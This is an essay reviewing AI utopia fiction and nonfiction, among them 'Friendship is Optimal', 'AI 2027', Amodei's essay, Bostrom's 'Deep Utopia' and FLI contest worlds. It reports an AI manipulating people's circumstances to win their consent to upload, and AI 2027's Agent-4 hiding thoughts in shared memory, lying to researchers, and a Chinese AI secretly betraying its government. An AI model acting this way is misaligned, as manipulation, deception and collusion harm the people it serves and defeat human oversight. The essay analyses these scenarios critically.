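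In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, a games company builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to run an online game based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI's only goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It can copy people's minds into the game, but only with their consent. Inside, people become ponies, live in worlds designed to suit them and are very happy. As more and more people agree to go, civilisation outside collapses, and the AI dismantles Earth to build more computers.

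The programmers did most of the job well. The AI cares about what people value, and somebody who loved difficult mathematics could go on doing it forever, though as a pony. Nobody would have chosen ponies as a condition of all future happiness, but the AI imposes that condition because the company was making a pony game.

Readers disagree about whether *Friendship is Optimal* portrays a good outcome. According to TV Tropes, some people needed to be told that the story is meant as cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. In a forum discussion of the same name, one reader took a position between the two. Most humans survive as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves, which the reader called "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" for people who were careless with such technology. Other groups in the story were trying to build the same kind of AI.

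Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. Readers who agree about life as a pony can still disagree about whether the AI saved humanity or ruined it. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, the pony world 20 and extinction nothing. If humanity had a 10 per cent chance of the best future and would otherwise have died out, its prospects were worth 10, and the pony world is twice as good. If the chance was 60 per cent, its prospects were worth 60, and the pony world is only a third as good.

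They may also disagree about consent. The programmers made a rule about what people must say, but didn't limit what the AI may do to get them to say it. TV Tropes points out that the AI understands people so well, and has so much influence over the world, that it could arrange events until almost anyone would agree. For example, a man might finally say yes after his friends have all left, his town has no doctor and his power has failed. He would mean it, but the AI would have helped to create the conditions that made him say it.

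The AI doesn't extend the offer to intelligent beings on other planets. It harvests their worlds for material because its goal covers only humans. That makes the outcome hard to call good unless aliens don't matter morally, and the story would have been easier to read as wish fulfilment if Iceman had left them out.

Iceman has since played down the story as a forecast, insisting in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" and that systems such as GPT don't maximise a goal and are not agents. The claim about agents is already out of date, since companies now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The claim about goals holds up better, because developers shape a model's behaviour through training and written guidance rather than by typing in a single aim for it to maximise. They could still make a mistake like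 the one in the story by training a system that serves people well in most ways but has one odd requirement that nobody notices in time.

### Doubts from an interviewer

A more recent piece, an interview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, has no plot. A writer interested in AI safety describes a personal utopia while the interviewer raises doubts. In this utopia, a single powerful system protects weaker ways of life from those that would crowd them out, much as a gardener protects flowers from brambles. At first, people notice only that bad things have stopped happening. Chronic illnesses heal, wars wind down and cars no longer hit anyone. Then a conversation begins about what everyone wants to do next.

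The interviewer asks where meaning would come from if people could do whatever they liked forever. The writer suggests a community of hunter-gatherers who must store enough food for the winter. If they fail, some of them "die", which means they move to a land of the ancestors, and their friends can sometimes speak to them or work to bring them back. The interviewer says this sounds like a very enjoyable game. The writer concedes that something is lost when people choose their own dangers, but thinks the loss is small compared with what happens now. The writer's example is a medieval peasant whose child died of smallpox, a real challenge that the peasant would not have chosen.

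Some of the interviewer's other doubts are harder to answer. People who hate advanced technology could have a planet of their own, but many of them would want to stay on Earth. The writer calls this the Jerusalem problem and proposes something like a trade, in which the people who love Earth most give up their share of the rest of the universe to stay, and the others take a galaxy instead. This could greatly reduce the number of people competing for Earth. It wouldn't help if two groups wanted the same hill and neither would trade it for any number of galaxies, and the writer accepts that the system would sometimes have to overrule somebody.

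The format avoids some of the dullness of utopias because the disagreement is real. It also lets the speaker say "I don't know", which a novelist can't easily do in the middle of a scene.

### The slowdown ending of "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean put nearly all the conflict before the good future in *AI 2027* (April 2025). Their scenario describes, month by month, how an imaginary American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. By late 2027 its researchers have evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they carry on, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, events go roughly like this:

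1. The committee restricts Agent-4 and cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to exchange thoughts humans can't read.
2. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them lying and shut the system down.
3. The company returns to an older model and brings in many outside safety researchers. The government gives it the computing power of its American rivals, so that the US can slow down without losing its lead over China.
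4. The researchers build a new series of models that reason in plain English, which lets people check what they are thinking, and manage to align them.
5. The aligned models become superintelligent in 2028. China's AI, which nobody has aligned, secretly bargains with the American one for resources in space and betrays its own government.
6. Robots, cures and new sources of energy spread quickly, poverty disappears, and by 2030 people are starting to settle the solar system.

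The world at the end is rich and peaceful, but a very small committee of executives and politicians controls the superintelligence and has most of the power. Everyone else depends on them not to abuse it. Protesters in China bring down the Communist Party with the help of AI-controlled drones. Most countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is controlled by the US in practice. A Chinese reader might reasonably see this outcome as a defeat for China.

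The authors describe this path as their best guess at how people might muddle through from a very bad position. They don't endorse many of the actions in it and don't think humanity should aim for it. They say it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

That last admission bears on a warning Kokotajlo had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about hopeful stories in which the writer sets the background conditions to "easy mode". *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem. Both endings share the same history up to the committee's vote, including the fast takeoff and the dangerous system, so the good ending doesn't rely on assuming that AI develops slowly. But voting to slow down is not enough, because the researchers then have only months to solve a problem that nobody has solved. If they fail, the slower path could end as badly as the other one.

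The story still offers a practical lesson. Companies now face a technical choice about whether to make models reason in language that people can read. Doing so would be useful whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard, and the choice would be much harder to make in the middle of the crisis in the story.

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei's essay has no characters and almost no story. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in October 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He covers five areas:

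- **Biology and physical health:** an end to most infectious disease and most cancer, and perhaps lifespans of about 150 years.
- **Neuroscience and mental health:** cures for most mental illness, and more control over ordinary moods and abilities.
- **Economic development and poverty:** growth in poor countries of perhaps 20 per cent a year, if things go very well.
- **Peace and governance:** a group of democracies that gains a lead in AI and uses it to protect itself and attract other countries.
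- **Work and meaning:** what people do when AI can do most jobs.

Dario Amodei's main claim in "Machines of Loving Grace" is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That would be a tenfold speedup. He doesn't expect a thousandfold one, because cells need time to grow, patients to recover, and regulators to approve drugs.

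Even a tenfold increase would be hard to achieve. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, and researchers spend two of them thinking and eight running experiments and trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would save only two years. To get the drug to patients in one year, it would also have to shorten the trials, for instance by finding early signs in the blood that show whether a treatment works. Amodei expects AI to do this, since he imagines it designing and directing experiments as well as analysing results. He also argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could have made them years earlier. His claim therefore depends more on how much of the waiting in medicine is necessary than on how capable the AI is.

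In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei says little about risks, although his company spends much of its time on them, because he wants to show what people could gain by avoiding them. He tries to avoid the tone of science fiction and sets aside mind uploading, which he considers possible in principle but unlikely within the ten years he covers. The essay therefore avoids most of what disturbs people about "Friendship is Optimal". It also doesn't explain how anyone aligned the "country of geniuses". Amodei wrote about the dangers mainly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could follow the struggle that takes up most of *AI 2027*.

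The closest the essay comes to a conflict is the contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. Amodei wants the democracies to stay ahead and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them. This is gentler than the drone-assisted revolution in *AI 2027*, but a government outside the group might see the offer as an ultimatum. Amodei admits that AI doesn't naturally favour democracy and that people would have to fight for this result.

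He is least certain about work and meaning. He thinks most people don't need to be the best in the world at something to enjoy it, and mentions that he spends plenty of time on video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which earns him money. He finds it harder to say how people would make a living once AI could do everything more cheaply, and suggests that society may need an economic system nobody has designed yet.

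## What would people do in the solved world of Deep Utopia?

Amodei was least sure about what people would do once AI could do every job. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (March 2024) addresses a harder version of that problem. On his page for the book, he supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. Machines can then do everything better than humans, including what people now do for themselves in their free time, and people can alter human nature at will. Bostrom asks what would be left to live for. On the launch page, he compares humanity to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure without having thought about what to do with it.

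Bostrom calls this a solved world, but he doesn't think everyone in it would get everything they want. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add another 20 metres, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both.

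### The ladder of utopias

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where, as Cuthbertson describes it in *AI and the meaning of life*, the walls were made of sausages and it rained cheese. Many people now have a full fridge and weekends off, and some of them suffer from boredom instead of hunger. Bostrom therefore sorts utopias by how much of the human condition they change:

| Kind of utopia | What has changed | What people still need to do |
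|---|---|---|
| **Governance and culture** | Society has better laws and customs. | Nearly everything, including hard work |
| **Post-scarcity** | There is plenty of everything people need. | Some of the work that produces it |
| **Post-work** | Machines do all the paid work. | Look after their own health, homes, children and education |
| **Post-instrumental** | Machines do those things better too. | Nothing, for any practical purpose |
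| **Plastic** | People can also reshape their bodies and minds as they like. | Nothing, and they can choose what they want to want |

Le Guin's dry moon belongs in the first row because its people have changed their institutions but are still poor. Bostrom is mainly interested in the last two rows.

In Bostrom's terms, a civilisation reaches technological maturity when its capabilities are close to the physical maximum. One of those capabilities is autopotency, the power to change one's own mental states. A bored person with this power could remove the boredom. ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary* explains that some limits would remain, because nobody can break the laws of physics and status would still be scarce. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, complains that Bostrom forgets that some people in utopia will be more equal than others. That seems unfair about status, though Bostrom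 says much less about power.

In a 2024 review on steve.blog, the investor Steve Jurvetson rejects the concept of technological maturity. He argues that each new idea combines older ones, so the supply of possible ideas grows faster than anyone can use it up. He may be right about ideas, but an endless supply of them wouldn't remove physical limits on technology, such as the speed of light.

Jurvetson has a better objection about timing. He expects AGI long before anyone can safely edit a brain or greatly extend a life, because regulators will restrict the experiments and side effects may take a century to appear. If so, there will be a long period in which machines do all the work but people still have the minds they have now. Amodei's compressed century would shorten that period, but people living through it will need Bostrom's answers for a post-work society more than those for a plastic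 one.

### Losing a job

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In shallow redundancy, they lose their jobs. In deep redundancy, they also lose the practical reasons for most of what they do outside work.

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people a century later would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom told Greenberg that people now work perhaps 25 per cent less, and that "overall greed has triumphed over sloth", because they spent most of the gains on consumption. But even people who wanted more couldn't earn it by working if machines did everything they could do, better and more cheaply. Bayesian Investor notes that they might still live in luxury on income from capital and land, if things go well.

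A few jobs may last longer because customers want a human to do them. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples. But customers who only want the worker to be conscious might accept a conscious machine, and then people would lose those jobs too.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work relatively superficial. Children and retired people already live without jobs, and nobody considers a child a failure for not having one. He wants a culture that prepares people for leisure, with schools that teach them to enjoy conversation, nature, games and art rather than to be useful. Matthew Hammerton, in his 2024 academic review of the book, finds this part especially persuasive, partly because Bostrom supports it with historical examples of leisured people.

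### Losing the reasons for everything else

Exercise illustrates deep redundancy. Today, a woman who wants a healthy heart has to run or do something similar. In a post-instrumental world, tiny machines could condition her body while she sleeps, and an implant could give her the enjoyment of running in cold air while she lies in bed. She would need to run only if she cared about actually having run.

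Shopping loses its purpose in a similar way. An AI that knew a shopper's taste better than she did could pick a better coat than she would ever find, so she would have no reason to go to the shops if all she wanted was the coat. She might still go because she likes an afternoon out with her sister, which a machine can't have for her, or because she cares about choosing the coat herself.

Learning should remain necessary for longer. Bostrom told Bi that to put Spanish directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read the settings of billions or trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to find and make changes that added the language without damaging anything else. He thinks this will take mature superintelligence, and that until then the best way to change your brain precisely is to read, think, talk and practise.

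Parenting is the most uncomfortable case. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute parent, and that each bit of "DIY parenting" might then mean "slightly harming your child". The substitute would be more patient at night and better at explaining fractions. It might even have whatever faults are good for a child to encounter.

When Bi raised this case, Bostrom answered that a relationship partly consists of valuing a particular person. If a robot that looked exactly like a ten-year-old girl's mother replaced the mother one night, the girl might never notice. She would still have lost her mother, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships will think that is bad.

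This is a good reason for the mother to stay, but a weaker one for becoming a parent in the first place, since a couple without a child have no existing relationship to honour. Parenting also couldn't fill a very long life. A woman who spent 50 years of a 10,000-year life raising children would have spent half of one per cent of her time on it.

People have always had to earn a living, cook and brush their teeth. Bostrom compares these practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them their shape. He wonders whether people without such needs would turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

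### Five answers

Bostrom answers the problem with five "rings of defence", each adding to the ones before. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, presents them in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

Bostrom's first answer is **pleasure**, which he concedes is intellectually uninteresting but says might be the most important answer. He thinks people dismiss it because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, whereas pleasure at technological maturity could be far better and do no damage. He also addresses the worry that a woman who feels bliss with her hand on a hot stove would leave it there. An invisible layer of sensors on her skin could pull her hand away without causing pain.

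He suspects that many critics would change their minds if they tried this sort of pleasure. Even if they did, that would prove little, because a strong enough pleasure could change nearly anyone's mind, as heroin has for many people who disapproved of it beforehand.

The second answer is **experience texture**, Bostrom's name for what an experience contains besides pleasure. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, much as some Christians expect to enjoy contemplating God. With enhanced minds, they could appreciate art that nobody can understand today. Alexander asks whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. He says Bostrom is unsure but suggests that people could adjust their standards of interest to notice ever finer differences. This looks a bit like cheating again, since someone who can adjust their taste to whatever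 is left could be satisfied with a wall of slightly different beige tiles.

**Activity for its own sake** is the third answer, and many people will find it the most familiar. Bostrom's example is drinking tea. You may get most of what Shakespeare offers within a few decades, but your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. Alexander adds walking the dog and reading a novel by the fire. Few people would call such a life fake, even if it isn't thrilling.

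**Artificial purpose** gives people something to strive for. A golfer could carry the ball to each of the 18 holes and drop it in, but the goal of golf includes using a club. Similarly, someone in a solved world could choose to build a boat without help from any machine. Everest climbers already accept this kind of limit, since they don't count a helicopter ride as a climb.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in two years, and whoever missed the fewest training sessions would win. If athletes could also redesign their bodies, officials would spend most of their time deciding what counted as an unfair advantage.

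It is somewhat reassuring that millions of people still play chess even though any phone can now beat the world champion. But the winner of a game between two evenly matched players is still uncertain, and Alexander thinks perfect knowledge would remove that uncertainty from weightlifting. Players could agree not to look at the forecasts, as people avoid hearing the score before they watch a recorded match, though that is harder if the answer is always a second away.

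Some climbers also want the danger to be real. Bostrom mentions places where utopia is suspended and nobody comes to the rescue, which was Alexander's favorite idea in the book. Suppose a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, and if they don't, a society that could easily save him lets him die. Alexander suggests a safe word, then asks whether the law should allow zones without one.

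### A song that nobody else can sing

The last answer, which Bostrom calls **sociocultural entanglement**, tries to find purposes that people haven't just made up for themselves. He described the simplest version to Greenberg with two people called A and B. It works like this, with invented details:

1. Rosa would like her grandson Tom to learn an old family song and sing it at her hundredth birthday.
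2. She wants Tom himself to learn it by practising, not somebody else to perform it.
3. Tom loves her and wants her to have what she would like.
4. A machine could sing the song far better, but Rosa would not then have what she wanted.
5. Tom can therefore get what he wants only by practising the song.

Tom's purpose differs from a golfer's because his giving up would affect someone else. He also can't fulfill it by cheating. If he sent a robot that looked just like him, Rosa might go home happy, but she would be wrong to believe that her wish had come true.

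In a plastic utopia, though, Rosa could edit the wish out of her mind whenever she liked, and Tom would lose his purpose. Her reason for having the wish also matters. Bostrom says that people could give a friend a purpose by deliberately coming to want something from them. Alexander, who finds the scheme a little gimmicky, describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. If Rosa had taken up an interest in the song only to keep Tom busy, he would be like an employee whose boss invents tasks for him. The arrangement works much better if she has wanted to hear the song since she was a girl.

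The wishes of the dead are harder to change. If Rosa's own grandmother had hoped that her descendants would keep singing the song, none of them could now persuade her to stop caring about it. Bostrom expects much of the purpose in a solved world to come from traditions and ancestors in this way. If a village built robots to perform its harvest dance, it would have ended the tradition, even if the robots danced perfectly.

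Alexander has doubts about religious traditions. With vastly greater intelligence, people might find out which religion is true, if any. Worship could then become a routine obligation, and people with no unmet needs might have nothing to pray for. This would be a serious problem for anyone whose religion depends on faith. It would be less serious for the many people who already keep religious festivals without believing in God, for their families and to keep the custom going.

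Bostrom thinks there may be many such reasons that people hardly notice at present. He compares them to stars, which can't be seen during the day because the sun is so bright. The sun stands for urgent problems such as war and illness. He thinks that if people solved those problems, they would be right to care more about things like honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This may be true, but people with nothing urgent left to do would also have a strong motive to believe it.

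### Interestingness, fulfilment, richness, purpose and meaning

People who say that utopia would be empty may have several different complaints in mind. Bostrom separates five values that a life could lack. Roughly, they are:

- **Interestingness:** how interesting a life is, whether or not the person living it feels bored
- **Fulfilment:** how far someone develops and uses their best capacities
- **Richness:** how much a life contains, and how varied it is
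- **Purpose:** having a worthwhile aim that takes effort over time and makes use of one's abilities
- **Meaning:** having a purpose that takes up much of a life and serves something beyond it.

A monk who copies manuscripts for fifty years may have plenty of purpose and meaning but little variety, while a gambler who has lived in twelve countries may have had a rich and interesting life without knowing what it was for.

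Autopotency makes the first distinction important. Bostrom borrows Peer from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has altered his mind so that he delights in carving chair legs, and he has made hundreds of thousands of them. The alteration keeps him from ever feeling bored, but his life is still very boring. Anyone who cares only about how life feels will see nothing wrong with Peer's life.

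Bostrom suspects that humans value interestingness because curiosity helped their ancestors learn useful things. He also thinks it may run short. A toy xylophone teaches a one-year-old more, relative to what the child already knows, than a lecture series can teach an adult. For the world as a whole, he expects interestingness to peak around the arrival of superintelligence and decline after a decade or so, because people or machines will by then have made the most important discoveries. Jurvetson believes this forecast, one of the few definite ones in the book, is plainly false.

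Even if Bostrom is right, a person's life could stay interesting on a smaller scale. Most people today don't make important discoveries, and their friends don't usually find them less interesting for it. Bostrom compares life after the great discoveries to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns. In the Bi interview, he also suggests rationing mysteries. Someone who expected to live for thousands of years might save a few, like bottles of champagne from a rare year, and solve one now and then.

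Bostrom thinks fulfilment may cause fewer problems, because people might reach a point where they have enough of it. A pianist who has fully developed her talent could remain fulfilled by playing, without needing to take up a new instrument each century.

Meaning is the hardest of the five to supply. Bostrom discusses a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, in which a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. By that standard, people in a solved world would struggle to live meaningful lives, since machines would produce everything better. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life spent this way to be meaningful. For example, a woman could find meaning in spending centuries learning to appreciate every living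 thing in a forest, even if the forest did just as well without her.

Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory permits meaning in utopia, but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals, so his argument raises a question for people who already agree with Metz but doesn't refute them. Bostrom also suggests that enormous pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning, but Hammerton notes that he never explains how to weigh these values against each other. Utopia looks excellent if a life with ten times the pleasure and half the meaning is worth having, but it could be a disaster for people for whom no amount of pleasure can replace the feeling of being needed.

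### Lectures, a fox and a space heater

Bostrom presents all this as a week of lectures by an older version of himself. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, attend without being enrolled and afterwards argue about the lectures at the public baths. The lectures come with handouts and set readings, and a power cut and a fire alarm interrupt them. In the last lecture, a dean stops him just before he can reveal the meaning of life.

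One of the readings is a series of letters from Feodor the Fox to his uncle. Feodor lives in a forest where animals struggle to survive, and he wants to make the world better but doesn't know how. He and a learned pig devise a scheme to end the forest's suffering, but it fails. Alexander found only the vaguest connection between the letters and the lectures. Perhaps they are there for contrast, since people in a solved world have plenty of comfort but far less purpose than Feodor.

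The other main story is about a space heater. A very rich man dies and leaves his fortune to a foundation for the heater's benefit, because it was the only thing that ever improved his life. The trustees don't know how to benefit an object with no preferences, so they give it an AI, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent. A character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater, once it could speak, had asked to be changed back. Autopotency raises the same problem, because any gratitude a person feels after completely altering their own mind comes from the altered mind.

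Hammerton called the form a worthwhile experiment that did not wholly succeed. Jurvetson would have preferred fewer than 50 pages to the book's more than 500. Alexander liked the digressions but regretted that none of the stories takes place in a deep utopia. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write a story about people there whose lives a reader would recognise as happy and meaningful. His is the most telling complaint about the form, because such a story would have tested whether the five answers fit together into a life. But as Orwell and Karnofsky found, it might have failed as a story even if the life it described was good.

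Bostrom spent six years on *Deep Utopia*, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, but neither it nor his "Letter from Utopia" offers a blueprint. He told Greenberg that he wanted to help readers think for themselves, not sell a utopia or defend a thesis. He also told Cuthbertson's readers, in effect, that people should look for the best trajectory rather than the best final state.

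The book sets aside alignment, governance and the ethics of digital minds. Bostrom thinks most people's time should go into those problems, but that somebody should ask what comes after them. Hammerton expects many readers to think this a low priority. Bostrom answers this objection in the opening pages, saying that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases, like a particle accelerator, break human values into their parts. Hammerton accepts both points but complains that Bostrom never returns to them.

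The accelerator seems to be the better defence, because it works even if nobody ever reaches technological maturity. A man who imagines getting fit in his sleep can find out today whether he goes to the gym for his health or for the company. In another thought experiment, Bostrom asks what odds you would accept on a gamble between a perfect life and death. Someone who would accept even odds, and who weighs values only by their probabilities, must think the perfect life at least twice as good as the rest of their present one. Someone who would refuse a 99 per cent chance of the perfect life either expects very little from utopia or strongly dislikes risk.

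### Whose purpose?

Robin Hanson argues in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom's book is about people much like its author, namely left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom says little about honour, the pleasure of defeating enemies or having countless descendants. Hanson finds it hard to believe that people in the far future would share values that were not even typical in the past.

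Bostrom could answer that he has to start from somebody's values and that his readers share many of his. But the criticism matters especially for his fifth answer, which relies on people wanting things from each other. In a solved world, it would be easy to give a man traditions to honour, but harder to give him a real enemy to defeat unless someone else volunteered to be one. Bayesian Investor raises the opposite possibility, that people might stop needing a purpose at all. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer wonders why Bostrom mentions this only briefly when it may be a stronger argument than his main ones.

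Ginevra Davis complains in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that Bostrom never explores how nonhumans would fare at technological maturity, although a plastic utopia would mostly be home to new kinds of mind. In her view, a future ruled by people with our present biology and desires is a fantasy.

This complaint is only partly fair. Jurvetson had the opposite one, that nearly the whole book is about editing human biology. Bostrom writes that anyone who wanted to remain the best at some task would have to start transforming themselves early and go at close to full speed, so he doesn't seem to expect people to stay as they are. He also considers how conscious machines would affect the last human jobs, and the main character of the longest story about a single being's welfare is a space heater. In a footnote about predators, he mocks people who would preserve nature's cruelty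 for the sake of diversity. Cuthbertson understood the vision as one for any conscious being, including AI.

Davis is right about the main argument, though. The five answers are all for beings who started out as humans and miss being needed. A new AI might never have been needed for anything, or might have been designed to want nothing except work. Bostrom told Greenberg that he hopes the future will go well for animals and digital minds too, but he listed the ethics of such minds among the subjects the book leaves out, and he doesn't say what a good life for them would be. The heater's trustees face that question, and they answer it by making the heater more like a person.

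The number of minds also raises a practical problem. Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom brings up Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow resources, but leaves readers unsure how serious the problem is. A rough calculation suggests that it is serious. If nobody died and the population doubled every hundred years, it would be about a million trillion trillion times as large after 10,000 years. Ships travelling at the speed of light would by then have reached only part of our galaxy. People would therefore have to set and enforce a limit on how many new minds anyone could create. That would leave them with at least one political question, and Alexander thinks politics could be a source of meaning that Bostrom hardly considers.

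An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, draws a darker conclusion from the same large numbers. If each life in a vast future contained slightly less pleasure or meaning than we expect, the total loss would be enormous, and utopia might amount to "a mass production of meaninglessness". The essay admits that this arithmetic doesn't prove that lives would get worse. The same arithmetic would magnify a small improvement just as much. For someone deciding whether to want such a future, the size of the population makes it more important to know whether Tom's song and the 162,330th cup of tea are enough, but doesn't help answer that question.

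## What do these visions assume, and what do they leave out?

Bostrom says he is setting aside alignment and government to write about meaning. Most authors don't say what they leave out, and the gaps are easier to see if we ask the same questions about several works.

The table compares ten visions. Six are contest worlds whose makers the Future of Life Institute (FLI) interviewed at length: "To Light", "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central", "Crossing Points", "Digital Nations" and "Computing Counsel". The other four had no contest rules to follow: "Friendship is Optimal", *Deep Utopia*, "Machines of Loving Grace" and the slowdown ending of "AI 2027". The table omits "Letter from Utopia" and "Three Worlds Collide" because neither relies on superintelligent AI. For the contest worlds, the counts reflect what the makers chose to talk about, so an entry with a zero may still have mentioned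 the subject.

| Feature | Contest worlds (of 6) | Other works (of 4) | What FLI's rules required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author gives some method for keeping AI safe | 6 | 1: "AI 2027" | An answer of up to 250 words |
| The great powers stay in balance | 6 | 0 | A balance between the US, the EU and China |
| The gains from AI reach most people | 6 | 4 | Only a figure for inequality |
| Most people still live recognisably human lives | 5: all but "To Light" | 2: "AI 2027", "Machines of Loving Grace" | Two stories about a day in someone's life |
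| The interests of AIs are a main subject | 1: "Digital Nations" | 1: *Deep Utopia*, in the story of the space heater | Nothing |
| The welfare of animals is a main subject | 0 | 1: *Deep Utopia*, in the fox's letters | Nothing |
| Population growth causes difficulties | 1: "Digital Nations" | 1: *Deep Utopia* | Nothing |
| People have some way to undo a bad turn | 3: "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central", "Digital Nations" | 1: "AI 2027" | Nothing |

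All six contest worlds keep the great powers in balance because the rules required it. None of the four other works does. The US dominates at the end of "AI 2027", Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, countries collapse in "Friendship is Optimal", and Bostrom hardly discusses countries. Four works are a tiny sample, but the balance of power looks like FLI's assumption and not one that writers usually make.

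Entrants had more freedom over whether to share the wealth. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked only how inequality had changed, so they could have described a rich world where it had risen sharply. In FLI's interview about "To Light", the host says that many entries included some form of universal basic income. "Hall of Mirrors", where inequality persists, is an exception among the winners. Entrants knew that the judges wanted a world people would like to live in, which probably discouraged them from leaving anyone poor.

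The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published a gloomier vision three years before its 2022 contest. *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) describes a world with extreme but not catastrophic species loss, where AI-assisted attacks have killed people around the world. The 2022 rules excluded dystopias, major wars and global catastrophes but allowed for "ongoing challenges", so entrants could still have included some smaller losses of this kind.

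### Alignment in 250 words

Wagner thought many of the other entries were too gloomy about corporations and climate change and too optimistic about alignment. Under the Future of Life Institute announcement, he complained of "doomer vibes about megacorps and climate crisis" from writers who seemed not to know that alignment was hard.

The rules may help to explain this. In its first question, FLI asked entrants how humans were still alive after AGI had existed for years, so they knew from the start that alignment had gone well. The rules did not specify that companies had behaved well or that the climate had recovered. Most entrants had also lived through heatwaves and disputes with large companies, while in early 2022 few people had used an AI that could hold a conversation.

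Some entrants named a solution without explaining it. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) credits a global safety project built around a set of "Singularity Principles". Team Harmonic AGI credits "Unity Logic", a candidate master algorithm that made AI pursue harmony instead of speed, points and money, but doesn't give enough detail for a researcher to start building it. In "Core Central", according to notes by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, regulations require AI systems to be aligned, and countries that refuse to agree face sanctions. Such regulations could give companies a reason to look for an alignment method, but companies would still have to find one.

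Nobody has solved this problem, so it would be unfair to expect a contestant to solve it in 250 words. An entrant could still identify which problem had to be solved, as Yass did when he proposed reading an AI's expectations before its release. FLI's question at least prompted entrants to write an answer, while three of the four works outside the contest offer no method.

### Slow enough, and in time

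FLI asked every entrant for a new social institution, so all the contest worlds have one. Prediction markets, which are central to both "Peace Through Prophecy" and the Foresight Institute's winning world, "Cities of Orare", were the entrants' own choice.

Both worlds need the markets to spread before AI becomes too dangerous to control. In "Peace Through Prophecy", the reforms begin in 2024 with a Chinese campaign to automate local government, the near-war follows in 2038, and the safety agreement comes in 2040. In "AI 2027", AI becomes superintelligent in 2028. If AI moved that fast in Wagner's world, the agreement would come 12 years too late. Nobody knows which timeline is closer to the truth, but a reform that takes 16 years depends on AI developing slowly.

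Some authors give a reason for AI to develop slowly. In "Crossing Points" it is the cost of computing. In "Digital Nations", as the host explains in the Future of Life Institute interview, the digital persons don't want to upgrade themselves quickly because a sudden change would disturb their sense of self, and they become anxious if they process information too fast. This protects people only if every AI has such feelings, and a company that wanted a faster AI would have a reason to build one without them.

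Yass told FLI that AGI might arrive about four years after self-driving cars and be far more capable than people from the start. He thinks science fiction greatly overstates the chance that we will first spend a long time living with robots of roughly human ability.

### When nobody needs your work

Suppose AI does arrive slowly, each system does what its makers intend, and no country starts a war. Many of these visions treat that as most of the battle. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could still lose control of its future for good, without any AI ever rebelling. Their argument goes roughly like this:

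1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without them.
3. AI that works better and more cheaply than people removes this need.
4. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
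5. A failure in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

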